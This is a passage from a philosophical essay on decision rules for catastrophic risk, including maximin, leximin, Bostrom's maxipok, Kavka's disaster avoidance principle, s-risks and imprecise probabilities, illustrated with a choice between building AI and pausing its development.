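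### Whether leximin has the same problem

Leximin agrees with maximin whenever maximin has a definite answer. So for a chooser who ranks catastrophes finely, leximin also favors partying, by 2 to 1, and the second-worst outcomes never matter.

If all catastrophes are equally bad, leximin avoids the problem. A vacuum bubble gives every option the same outcome, and Maskin derives leximin partly from the condition that adding states in which all options do equally well should not change the choice. Adding a bubble to the AI example turns the lists into 0, 0, 40, 90 for building and 0, 0, 30, 90 for pausing. Leximin still favors building, but the third entry now decides the comparison.

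A milder form of the problem remains. Once the catastrophes cancel out, leximin bases the choice on the worst acceptable future, however unlikely it is. Suppose humanity might survive in a very poor but acceptable state, and one option would make life in that state slightly more comfortable. Leximin could favor that option even if the other would make an excellent future far more likely. The reasoning has the same form as in the party argument, though the improbable state that determines the choice is no longer extinction.

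Bostrom points out that economists also use "maximin" for a principle of the philosopher John Rawls, which his argument does not necessarily affect. Subject to certain constraints, Rawls's principle favors the social arrangement that gives the worst-off classes the best expectations. It compares groups of people within a society, whereas the maximin decision rule compares the possible results of an action. A small chance that everyone will die next year doesn't determine which society is best for its poorest members.

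The principles are mathematically close, and Maskin proves some of the results about leximin by treating each state of the world as a person and applying a theorem about social choice. But a person who is badly off under some arrangement really is badly off, while a bad state may never come about. Caring most about the worst-off person is therefore easier to defend than caring most about the worst possibility, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the other.

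### When the tie-breaker makes every decision

Bostrom's premise is that every option carries some chance of existential catastrophe. If a chooser treats all such catastrophes as equally bad, every option has the same worst case, so all options tie under maximin. Someone who follows maximin and breaks ties with maxipok will therefore choose exactly as someone who follows maxipok alone.

Maxipok can still be seen as a form of the worst-case approach. Sniedovich says that when no option meets a requirement in every state, the maximin problem has no solution, but the chooser might look for the option that meets it in the largest share of states. This is also a maximin problem in form. The chooser picks an option together with a set of states, and makes the set as large as possible while requiring the option to meet the requirement in every state in it. If the size of a set is measured by its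 probability, this rule is maxipok. Pausing guarantees an acceptable outcome in states with a total probability of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for building.

The translation is correct but proves little, because Sniedovich also writes problems with no uncertainty in this form, such as finding the smallest circle that contains a given set of points. He uses the name of Abraham Wald, the statistician who introduced maximin into statistical decision theory, only for cases in which the chooser knows nothing about which states are more likely. A rule that measures sets by their probability is not worst-case reasoning in that sense.

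A second answer keeps the absolute priority of the worst outcome but lets probabilities matter when worst outcomes tie. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a chooser may give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) extends the theory so that the worst outcome can have infinite weight. An option with a better worst outcome then always wins, as under maximin. But the extended rule also satisfies stochastic dominance, so if two options differ only in how likely their shared worst outcome is, it ranks the one where that outcome is less likely higher.

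The calculation uses a function R to give each outcome a weight, which is R of the chance of doing at least that well, minus R of the chance of doing better. One of the functions Easwaran lists is R(w) = −log(1 − w), which rises to infinity as w approaches 1. In the AI example, with natural logarithms, the outcome worth 90 has a weight of about 1.39 under both options. The outcome worth 40 under building has a weight of about 0.22, and the outcome worth 30 under pausing has a weight of about 1.61. The worst outcome has infinite weight under both options, but it is worth 0, so it cancels out of the comparison. Building scores about 134 and pausing about 173, so the rule favors pausing.

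If an option yields either a fixed good outcome or a catastrophe worth 0, this function assigns the same value to every halving of the chance of catastrophe. Cutting the chance from 20% to 10% raises the score by as much as cutting it from 0.2% to 0.1%, although the first cut is a hundred times larger in expected value. Eliminating the chance is worth infinitely more than either. A chooser could reasonably see this as the spirit of maximin, adapted to a world where some risk always remains. But it is a rival to maxipok rather than a defense of it as a tie-breaker, because the chooser must supply numbers for every probability and value, and the quality of the acceptable outcomes affects the result.

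The best reply is that worst-case reasoning is still useful if it ignores dangers that the choice cannot affect. Blume describes the protective criterion, which does this. To compare two options, the chooser ignores every state in which they yield the same value and applies maximin to the rest. A vacuum bubble destroys everything whatever we do, so the chooser ignores it. If one option could lead to a catastrophe that the other would avoid, and the reverse is never true, the protective criterion favors the safer option without using probabilities. Maxipok is then needed only when each option could cause a catastrophe that the other would prevent.

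Building and pausing are such a case. Once state 3 drops out, building is left with 0 and 40 and pausing with 30 and 0, so they still tie with a minimum of 0. On this view, only some decisions produce such a tie, and a cautious person facing one has a specific reason to turn to probabilities.

How far this reply succeeds depends on how many remote possibilities the chooser takes seriously. Almost any action might, through some chain of accidents, lead to a catastrophe that the alternative would have prevented. Bostrom treats anything that nobody can currently know to be safe as risky for the purposes of a decision. If the chooser gives every such possibility its own state, the options tie again in nearly all decisions, and maxipok applies.

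To prevent this, the chooser must leave some possibilities out of the table. People who use maximin in practice already do this. Sniedovich defines the set of states as the possible or plausible ones "under consideration", and insists that analysts justify studying only a small region of them. The natural justification is that the excluded possibilities are too improbable to matter, so the chooser relies on rough judgments of probability before comparing any worst cases.

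## Where the line between acceptable and catastrophic outcomes falls

To use maxipok, the chooser has to classify every outcome as either acceptable or an existential catastrophe. In the example of building AI or pausing, only outcomes worth 0 were existential catastrophes, and the futures worth 30 and 40 were acceptable. That line was stipulated, and someone could reasonably draw it higher.

Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes. He defines extinction and permanent stagnation in purely descriptive terms, but he defines flawed realization and subsequent ruination partly in terms of value. He gives no figure for the "small part" of possible value that a flawed realization allows, and he accepts that deciding whether a future belongs in this class requires a value judgment.

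Bostrom compares existential risk to concepts such as democracy. Some cases are easy to classify, since a black hole is clearly not a democracy, but others force people to take a stand on values. Nearly everyone would agree that humanity had failed if a small population lived miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers went unused. People are likely to disagree about a future in which humans have transformed their own nature, or one full of very happy minds that lacks some other important good. Bostrom also suggests that a technologically mature civilization that did nothing for wild animals might count as a flawed realization, if helping them matters enough.

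Doubt about values also affects estimates of how likely an OK outcome is. Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that will give humanity any future it asks for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked like the best possible one but was dismally flawed. Two people who agree on every fact about what AI would do could still disagree about the probability of an OK outcome if their values differ. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, argues that abstract and ambiguous definitions often mask moral and empirical assumptions, which can distort the policies researchers recommend. Maxipok is open to this criticism because a "probability of catastrophe" sounds like a purely factual estimate but also depends on values.

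### How the line can decide the answer

Suppose an outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below some line. In the example, building yields 0, 40 or 90 and pausing yields 30, 0 or 90, in states with probabilities of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75. Moving the line changes maxipok's choice:

| Position of the line | Risk of catastrophe from building | Risk of catastrophe from pausing | Maxipok's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
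| Between 0 and 30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Pause |
| Between 30 and 40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Build |
| Between 40 and 90 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None (tie) |

If the line moves from 29 to 31, the future worth 30 becomes a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe from pausing rises fivefold, so pausing is no longer the maxipok choice, although nothing about the world or the value of any future has changed.

If one option stochastically dominates another, it is at least as safe wherever the line between acceptable and catastrophic outcomes falls, so the exact position hardly matters. If neither option dominates, some positions of the line favor one and some favor the other, so the chooser needs a reason to draw the line in a particular place.

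How often the exact position of the line matters depends on how many possible futures lie near it. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom's remark that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful when they vary continuously. If no likely future were worth between 5 and 80, almost any reasonable line would give the same answer.

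### Attempts to define the line

The simplest definition of existential catastrophe counts only extinction. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) argue against it with an example in which an inescapable totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and a supervolcano kills everyone thousands of years later. Under this definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, even though the regime's takeover did most of the damage. Someone who applied maxipok with this definition and looked only a few centuries ahead would see no risk in a permanent pause and would favor it.

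The definition could also exclude an AI takeover, since the AI might itself be Earth-originating intelligent life. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, therefore specifies life that is both intelligent and sentient, but still finds a definition based on extinction too narrow.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider a regime that leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. It is unclear whether this is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which requires a permanent loss of potential, because people might still get free. Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves prefers a version that also requires the loss to be permanent. The baseline for measuring the fraction is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity.

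Greaves thinks "a large fraction" is unavoidably vague, and says 90% and 50% would both be reasonable. In the AI example, the expected value of the future is about 70 whichever option the chooser takes, and extinction is worth 0. If the threshold is a 90% loss, the line falls near 7 and maxipok favors pausing. If it is a 50% loss, the line falls near 35 and maxipok favors building.

Tying the line to expected value also makes the choice depend, oddly, on the quality of a future that is the same under both options. In state 3, neither danger is real and both options lead to a future worth 90. If that future were worth only 60, the expected value would be about 50, the 50% line would fall near 25, and maxipok would favor pausing. If it were worth 180, the line would rise to about 70 and the options would tie.

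Another difficulty is that this definition classifies events by how bad the prospects look when they happen, not by how things turn out. Suppose one option carries a 10% chance of a global dictatorship, from which humanity would have a 40% chance of recovering fully, and another carries an 8% chance of extinction. The dictatorship would destroy more than half of the expected value, so by the 50% standard it is a catastrophe even if people later escape it. Maxipok then favors the option that risks extinction, because its chance of catastrophe is 8% rather than 10%. If only the final result matters, the dictatorship option has a 6% chance of ending badly, so maxipok favors that one.

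The second verdict is more sensible, since a future in which humanity recovers fully is not lost. Cotton-Barratt and Ord can describe the recovery as an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value, and they call the chance of such an event "existential hope". But maxipok doesn't count existential hope, so someone who uses their definition has to add a way of counting recoveries.

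Greaves also considers defining catastrophe by the value actually lost, which suits maxipok better. Under this definition, helping someone across the road could count as an existential catastrophe if it unpredictably led to a permanent dictatorship a century later. That is an awkward way to classify events, but it matters little for maxipok, which needs only the probability that the future ends up on the catastrophic side of the line.

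Bostrom defines existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's "potential", and Greaves examines several readings of that word. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, perhaps nothing ever reduces it, because even after extinction a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. No event would then be an existential catastrophe, and every option would tie under maxipok. If potential means how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could, a pause that lasts forever because people keep putting off the launch would not be a catastrophe, since they could have ended it at any time. Maxipok would then favor pausing. Greaves rejects both readings and argues that the best reading makes potential equivalent to expected value.

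Definitions from the wider study of risk do not settle where the line falls either. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* discusses three without endorsing any. Under Martin Peterson's definition, an outcome is catastrophic if its value is at or below a threshold. Maxipok already uses such a threshold, and the definition does not specify what it should be.

Ralph Keeney's definition of catastrophic risk ranks risks without drawing a line between acceptable and catastrophic outcomes. If two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one with the larger but less likely disaster is more catastrophic. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. Stefánsson notes that "deaths" can stand for other kinds of losses. Suppose one option has a 1% chance of losing 100 units of value and another has a 2% chance of losing 50. If both losses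 count as catastrophic, maxipok favors the first option because catastrophe is less likely, even though that option carries the more catastrophic risk by Keeney's definition.

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, defined a catastrophe as a harm so great and sudden that it seems discontinuous with the events before it. An AI that suddenly seized control would qualify. A pause that became permanent through repeated postponement probably would not, because no single day would look very different from the day before. Under this definition, maxipok would again favor pausing, but only because the definition leaves out slow disasters, which may destroy just as much.

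None of these definitions gives a line that everyone has to accept, so a careful user of maxipok should try several reasonable lines and see whether the choice stays the same. If it changes, as it does here when the line moves from 29 to 31, the disagreement is about how bad a future worth 30 would be, and more precise probability estimates may not resolve it.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

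The example treats 0 as the worst possible value, but some futures might be worse than no future. Bostrom ranks such "hellish" outcomes as more severe than "crushing" ones like extinction. Maxipok does not distinguish between them, because both are catastrophes.

Bostrom allows that a lesser catastrophe might be the only way to prevent a worse one. Even then, maxipok gives no reason to prefer the lesser one, because the probability of an OK outcome is zero either way. Bostrom also suggests that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end its own existence, in the fairly unlikely event that long and careful deliberation showed a quick end to be better than continuing. If humanity ended itself before reaching technological maturity, that would count as an existential catastrophe however good the reasons were.

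In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi describe "Common-sense Infernotopia", a future in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can let this future happen or use a powerful technology that will either bring civilization to a painless end first or make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times larger is ten times worse, the gamble is worth taking when the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. (The paper mistakenly attaches this figure to the chance of a painless end, which would have to be above 90%.)

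Maxipok is indifferent between these options whatever the probabilities, because painless extinction, the hell and the larger hell are all existential catastrophes. Maximin rejects the gamble even if the chance of the larger hell is one in a billion. Neither rule lets the decision-maker weigh a good chance of ending the suffering against a small chance of increasing it.

MacAskill and Assadi conclude that badness has no lower limit, since making a hell bigger always makes it worse. They use this to criticize the view that goodness has a fairly low upper limit. If a pleasant future on the scale of the solar system is already close to the best possible, a hell that used all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach could be more than 10²² times as bad as that future is good. Even a minuscule chance of such a hell would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and promoting extinction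 might be one of the best things to do, which is the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

### Risks of astronomical suffering

A separate literature deals with "s-risks", or suffering risks. In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), Althaus and Gloor define these as risks of events that cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to expected future suffering. They object that Bostrom's definition of existential risk "lumps together" events that cause vast suffering and events that merely end humanity or limit its potential. They also worry that an AI indifferent to suffering might create huge numbers of minds, as workers or in simulations, and that many of these minds might suffer.

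Vast suffering can also occur in an outcome that maxipok treats as OK. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. This is an s-risk, but happy beings would still outnumber unhappy ones by ten billion to one, so humanity would have lost little of its potential.

*S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) sorts futures by whether they involve an existential risk, an s-risk or both. Uncontrolled AI could be both, while an empty universe would be only an existential risk. A civilization that depended on "suffering subroutines", parts of computer programs that can suffer, might be only an s-risk. Baumann adds that the classification depends on what "potential" means. Someone who thinks a future is valuable only if it contains no severe suffering will count every s-risk as an existential risk too, and will therefore assign a lower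 probability to an OK outcome.

Greaves describes another case that could fall on the acceptable side. In the 21st century, a powerful sadist creates more people than humanity could expect to have from 2200 onwards, and tortures all of them throughout their lives. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The loss could be as great as the loss from extinction, but the damage to humanity's prospects is not permanent. Greaves considers the case unrealistic and sees a reason to exclude it from the definition of existential catastrophe. If it is excluded, maxipok classes this future as OK.

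### What changes when some catastrophes are worse than others

Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0 and a future of vast suffering is worth −1,000. Two options have these invented probabilities:

| | Good future (100) | Extinction (0) | Vast suffering (−1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Option B | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

If the chooser treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad, the worst cases tie, and maxipok selects B because its chance of a good future is one percentage point higher. To gain that point, the chooser accepts a 3% chance of something far worse than extinction, and B's expected value is only 61, compared with 90 for A.

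If the chooser gives vast suffering its own value, the worst cases no longer tie, so maximin selects A and maxipok isn't needed. Maximin could also settle the AI example. It favors pausing if an escaped AI would fill the world with suffering and a permanent pause would only limit humanity's achievements. It favors building if the pause would require a regime so cruel that life under it would be worse than the suffering the AI would cause.

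Worst cases can still tie when catastrophes are ranked. If A also had a one-in-a-trillion chance of the same vast suffering, both worst cases would be −1,000. Maxipok would again choose B, even though vast suffering is 30 billion times more likely under B than under A.

The chooser could solve this by lowering the line so that only vast suffering counts as a catastrophe. Maxipok would then select A. But the chooser would also have to accept a much higher risk of extinction to reduce the risk of vast suffering even slightly.

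Some people would welcome that priority. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, denies that a lack of positive value is a disaster. In his view, there is nothing bad about a planet that stays lifeless. He also thinks it especially wrong to expose people to a risk of great harm, without their consent, so that others can enjoy a benefit that does not relieve anything bad. Getting an injured person to hospital may justify driving fast and putting pedestrians at some extra risk, but increasing someone's pleasure does not. Knutsson concludes that measures against extinction should generally be limited to those that do not make severe suffering on a large scale more likely, a condition Option B does not meet.

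### Whether such outcomes are too unlikely to matter

A defender of maxipok can reply that futures worse than extinction are too unlikely to change how real options rank. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni accepts that the worst of these futures seem much less likely than human extinction. If B had a one-in-a-million chance of vast suffering and the rest of its 9% risk were extinction, its expected value would be almost 91 and maxipok would be right to favor it.

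The reply depends on both how bad and how likely the suffering would be. B's extra percentage point of safety is worth one unit of value, so a 0.1% chance of an outcome worth −1,000 cancels it. If the outcome were worth −10,000, a 0.01% chance would be enough. If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, no probability above zero is small enough to ignore in every case.

Baumann argues that the probability of vast suffering is not negligible, because such suffering could arise in many unrelated ways, including some that nobody has yet imagined. If ten independent scenarios each had a probability of 0.1%, the chance of at least one occurring would be almost 1%. He also cites factory farming as a smaller precedent, in which people adopted an efficient technology despite the immense suffering it caused.

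These arguments make the danger of vast suffering hard to dismiss, but it may not change a particular choice. If vast suffering were equally likely under both options, it would lower their expected values by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. A defender of maxipok therefore needs to claim only that the risk is similar under both options. That claim is least convincing when one option keeps humanity alive by making a cruel future more likely, or when an attempt to control AI could fail in a way that causes suffering instead of extinction.

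People who agree on the probabilities may still weigh suffering differently. Baumann reports Althaus's suggestion to multiply the weight a person gives suffering relative to happiness by the ratio of suffering to happiness they expect. Someone who gives a unit of suffering 100 times the weight of a unit of happiness, but expects ten times as much happiness as suffering, gets 100 × 0.1 = 10. Since this is above 1, that person considers the expected future bad overall, and making humanity's survival more likely without improving the future would, by their values, make things worse.

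## What the rule needs to know about probabilities

Once the chooser has defined catastrophe, maxipok requires them to judge which option is less likely to end in one. That is awkward for someone who starts from maximin, because people usually defend maximin for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. The chooser needs some knowledge of the probabilities to break a tie this way, and if they have it, they must explain why they ignored it when they applied maximin.

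### When worst-case reasoning makes sense

Few defenders of maximin recommend it for every choice, because it can give up the chance of a large gain to avoid a small loss, as in Arrow's example. John Rawls gave three conditions under which maximin is reasonable. He was thinking of people who must choose principles of justice without knowing what position they will hold in society. In 2006, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to defend precaution against threats such as climate change, and added a fourth, that the threats be realistic. On Gardiner's version, maximin is a sensible rule when:

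- the chooser cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or has only extremely insecure knowledge of it;
- the chooser cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The buyer pays a premium that matters relatively little to them in order to avoid a loss they could not accept.

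When every option could end in existential catastrophe, Rawls's conditions about gains and unacceptable outcomes no longer support maximin. No option has an acceptable minimum for maximin to guarantee, and rejecting one option still leaves the danger of an unacceptable outcome. Someone who accepts maximin only on Rawls's conditions therefore has no reason to use it to choose between building AI and pausing, and would use maxipok instead from the start.

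Part of the reasoning still applies, though. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition about gains as a claim that some outcomes are too bad for any potential gain to outweigh. Someone who wants a guaranteed minimum for that reason, but has no option that guarantees one, would naturally try to make the unacceptable outcomes as unlikely as possible.

People using maxipok still need to know something about likelihood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "uncertainty" for cases in which people know the possible outcomes but have either no information about their probabilities or only partial or imprecise information. Maxipok is useless when they have no such information. *'We simply do not know'* describes regulators in this position, who know that several outcomes are possible but cannot give a probability, or even a range, for any of them. When people have partial or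 imprecise information, they may know enough to say which option is more dangerous. Gardiner's phrase "extremely insecure" seems to allow for this.

People who favor worst-case reasoning out of caution rather than ignorance don't face this tension. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes the view that we should decide pessimistically because we lack sharp probabilities from the view that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when we know how likely they are. Someone who holds the second view can use probabilities to break a tie.

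### A comparison without numbers

The main reply to the tension is that maxipok requires only a judgment that one event is more likely than another (a comparative probability), not a number for either. A person can be confident that a frayed rope is more likely to snap than a new one without knowing how often either kind snaps.

In the simplest case, the rule only needs to know which option is more likely to avoid catastrophe. *Generalized Qualitative Probability* discusses a postulate of the statistician Leonard Savage about bets with only two possible results, a high prize and a low one. Savage held that if someone would rather stake the high prize on rain than on snow, they should have the same preference whatever the two prizes are. Suppose the high prize is an acceptable future and the low one is a catastrophe. If all acceptable futures are equally good and all catastrophes equally bad,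 someone who thinks pausing is more likely to lead to an acceptable future should pause, and they don't need numbers for the probabilities or for the value of the future to decide this.

Comparisons of probability are less useful when outcomes come in many grades. *Decision-making Under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* (2013) studies choosers who can rank outcomes from worst to best and events from least to most likely, but have no common scale for the two. Their choices are either very risky or indecisive. In one example, taken from Savage, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it straight into the bowl saves washing a saucer if the egg is fresh but ruins the omelette if it is rotten. A cook who thinks the egg is probably fresh and chooses the action more likely to turn out better will break it into the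 bowl, because a ranking alone doesn't show that five eggs matter more than a clean saucer.

Maxipok avoids this result because the chooser has already drawn a line between acceptable and catastrophic outcomes. If a ruined omelette is the only catastrophe, the cook uses the saucer. The chooser needs so little information about probability only because the line provides a lot of information about value. Stewart (2024) points out in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that drawing such a line in a substantive way requires strong assumptions about how well we can measure value.

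### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a rule of this kind in 1980, more than twenty years before Bostrom named maxipok. He was considering whether a superpower should keep threatening nuclear retaliation, which risked nuclear war, or give up its weapons, which risked domination by its rival. Kavka thought war would be the worse disaster, but that deterrence was less likely to lead to war than disarmament was to lead to domination.

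Kavka argued that neither expected utility nor maximin could plausibly settle a superpower's choice between nuclear deterrence and disarmament. *Is Nuclear Deterrence Paradoxical?* (Seager 1984) explains that he relied on a rough idea of how likely each disaster was under each policy, but thought that nobody had reliable knowledge of the probability of nuclear war. Without that, the superpower could not calculate an expected utility. The trouble with maximin is that it ignores how likely each disaster is. If the only disaster deterrence risks is war, and the only one disarmament risks is domination, maximin favors disarming even when war has a one-in-a-million chance and domination is almost certain.

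Kavka's alternative was the disaster avoidance principle, which McMahan quotes and criticizes in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986). It applies under what Kavka called two-dimensional uncertainty, where the chooser has no reliable numbers for either the probabilities or the values but is confident about how to rank them. Kavka held that it is then rational to choose the option that "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence", provided disaster is not too likely. He conceded that if war were highly probable under deterrence, avoiding disaster altogether would be a "forlorn hope", and the superpower should care more about ending up with the lesser disaster.

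Kavka concluded that deterrence was permissible by utilitarian standards. He thought it offered the better chance of avoiding both disasters, even though it made the worse one more likely.

Kavka's principle has the same form as maxipok, but the two can favor different policies because his disasters need not be existential. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), he allows that retaliation might put enough fallout, ash and dust into the atmosphere to destroy the human race. Domination by a rival superpower would be an existential catastrophe only if it permanently ruined humanity's prospects. Otherwise, maxipok favors whichever policy is less likely to lead to a war that ends or ruins humanity's future, regardless of the risk of domination.

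### Why ranking the dangers may not be enough

McMahan's most damaging objection is that Kavka compared only two of the four relevant probabilities, since either policy could lead to either disaster. Kavka assumed that war under deterrence was less likely than domination after disarmament. The case that deterrence was safer overall would be stronger if domination under deterrence were also no more likely than war after disarmament, but McMahan thinks the opposite is plausible. A country with no nuclear weapons is a poor target for a first strike, and even supporters of deterrence warned that a small strategic weakness might let the Soviet Union coerce the United States into surrender.

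If McMahan is right, a ranking of the four dangers does not show which policy is safer. The numbers below are invented, and no future contains both disasters.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| War under deterrence | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Domination under deterrence | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| War after disarmament | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Domination after disarmament | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| **Total risk under deterrence** | 0.15 | 0.15 |
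| **Total risk after disarmament** | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The order of the four dangers is the same in both cases, from war after disarmament (the least likely) to domination after disarmament (the most likely). Yet deterrence is safer in case 1 and disarmament in case 2.

The choice between building AI now and pausing raises the same problem. In the simplified example, each option had only one route to catastrophe, so knowing which route was more likely was enough. In reality, AI built now might escape control or help someone set up a permanent tyranny, while a pause might never end or might leave humanity exposed to some other danger. Someone who can rank these routes by likelihood may still not know which option has the higher total probability of catastrophe. The ranking is enough only if each route under one option can be paired with its own route under the other that is at least as likely.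 Otherwise, the chooser needs either rough estimates of the probabilities or a direct judgment about which total is higher.

McMahan also objects that Kavka's principle ignores how much worse war would be than domination. McMahan prefers a principle on which a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely, as long as the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and there are no other large drawbacks. In case 1, disarming lowers the chance of war by 0.09 and raises the chance of domination by 0.15. If war is twice as bad as domination, disarming is the better policy, even though it makes disaster of some kind more likely.

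This second objection matters less for a tie-breaker. If the worst cases are equally bad, there is no lesser disaster to settle for, so neither McMahan's principle nor Kavka's concession about forlorn hopes applies. The objection applies again if the chooser has only pretended that the catastrophes are equal. McMahan's principle also requires more information than Kavka's, because the chooser must judge whether one change in probability is much larger than another. McMahan grants that the principle can mislead, since it might be rational to prefer deterrence if disarmament would make domination nearly certain.

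Other critics doubt that anyone knows even the direction of the effects. Räikkä, reviewing *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, calls it unproven that deterrence decisively reduces the likelihood of war, and suggests that peace probably has deeper economic causes. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* notes that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty, and that analysts often do not know whether a proposed measure, such as cutting arsenals, would do more good than harm. Judging which of two options is riskier is therefore not always easier than putting a number on each risk. We can easily compare a frayed rope with a new one because we understand how ropes fail and have seen many of them do so, but we have no such record of superpowers disarming.

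### Imprecise probability

Between a single precise probability and complete ignorance lies imprecise probability, in which a set of probability assignments represents what a person believes. Each assignment in the set might come from an expert or a model that the person cannot dismiss. Suppose a chooser takes three assignments seriously:

| Assignment | Risk of catastrophe from building | Risk of catastrophe from pausing |
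|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The risk from building ranges from 0.05 to 0.40 and the risk from pausing from 0.02 to 0.15, but building is riskier on every assignment in the set. The ranges alone don't show this because they overlap, but no assignment combines a 0.05 risk from building with a 0.15 risk from pausing. Maxipok therefore favors pausing, even though the chooser cannot say whether the risk from building is one in twenty or two in five.

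Sets of this kind can represent comparative judgments exactly. In Stewart's framework, one event is at least as probable as another if every assignment in the set makes it so. If the assignments disagree, the chooser cannot compare the two events. Stewart uses the framework to study a version of the precautionary principle that is very close to maxipok: if one act is more likely than another to lead to a catastrophic outcome, it is unacceptable in a choice between the two. (He proves that this principle conflicts with another plausible condition on choice.)

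In the extreme case of complete ignorance, the set contains every possible probability assignment. One event is then certain to be at least as probable as another only if it includes the other, as "rain or snow" includes "rain". Maxipok can therefore rank two options only when one ends in catastrophe in every state where the other does, and the protective criterion already settles such cases. A chooser in complete ignorance cannot use maxipok to decide between building and pausing, because neither option's catastrophic states include the other's.

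### When the assignments disagree

Suppose the chooser also takes seriously a fourth assignment, D, which gives building a risk of 0.05 and pausing a risk of 0.15. Perhaps someone has argued convincingly that only a very oppressive regime could enforce a pause, and that such a regime would last. Building is now riskier on three assignments and safer on one, so maxipok gives no answer. Siding with the majority of assignments would not help, because the number of assignments is as arbitrary as the number of states was under leximin. The chooser could change the count by splitting A into two nearly identical assignments, without learning anything.

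One response is to accept that both options are permissible. Bradley, in a thesis on scientific uncertainty and decisions, discusses two rules that often have this result. Adapted to maxipok, Isaac Levi's rule permits any option that is the least risky on at least one assignment. Peter Walley's more permissive rule rejects an option only if some single alternative is less risky on every assignment. With two options the rules always agree, and here they permit both. They can differ when there is a third, such as building slowly:

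| Assignment | Build | Pause | Build slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Building slowly is never the least risky option, so Levi's rule excludes it. Walley's rule permits it, because pausing is riskier than building slowly on D and building is riskier on the other three. Neither rule settles whether to build or pause. Bradley draws largely negative conclusions and holds that deciding under such severe uncertainty is inevitably difficult.

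A cautious chooser could instead pick the option whose highest risk is lowest. That favors pausing over building, because the risk of pausing is at most 0.15, while the risk of building could be as high as 0.40. This rule applies maximin to the probability assignments, and it has maximin's weakness. If one pessimist persuaded the chooser to add an assignment of 0.10 for building and 0.45 for pausing, the rule would favor building, however little the chooser trusted the pessimist.

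Another possibility is to give the assignments weights and average them. With equal weights, building has a risk of about 0.16 and pausing a risk of about 0.11. The chooser adopted a set of assignments because they had no basis for such weights, so these averages may be less reliable than they look. But the chooser can also work backwards to find how much weight D would need to make building safer. If the other three share the remaining weight equally, pausing is safer unless D gets more than about 52%. Working backwards seems the most useful of the responses, because a chooser who cannot say exactly how plausible D is may still be sure that it is less plausible than the other three combined.

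If even that fails to break the tie, the chooser can turn to a rule that uses no probabilities, such as leximin or minimax regret. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes minimax regret as a rival to maximin for precautionary decisions. An option's regret in a given state is the gap between its value and the value of the best option in that state, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the original example, the largest regret is 30 for building, in the state where AI escapes, and 40 for pausing, in the state where the pause never ends, so minimax regret favors building, as leximin does. Unlike leximin, minimax regret depends on the sizes of these gaps, so the chooser must assign numbers to the values of outcomes.

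It is often wise to put off a choice until better evidence rules out some of the probability assignments. Here, though, delay is not neutral, because developers will either pause or build in the meantime.

### Probability as a matter of evidence

Bostrom does not accept that the probabilities are missing. In his 2013 paper, he says the relevant sense of probability is epistemic, roughly the degree of belief an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. His example is a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. The lion is either there or not, and there may be no statistics on lions in caves, but the cave is unsafe for someone who cannot tell. They should stay out if the expected harm of going in outweighs the expected benefit.

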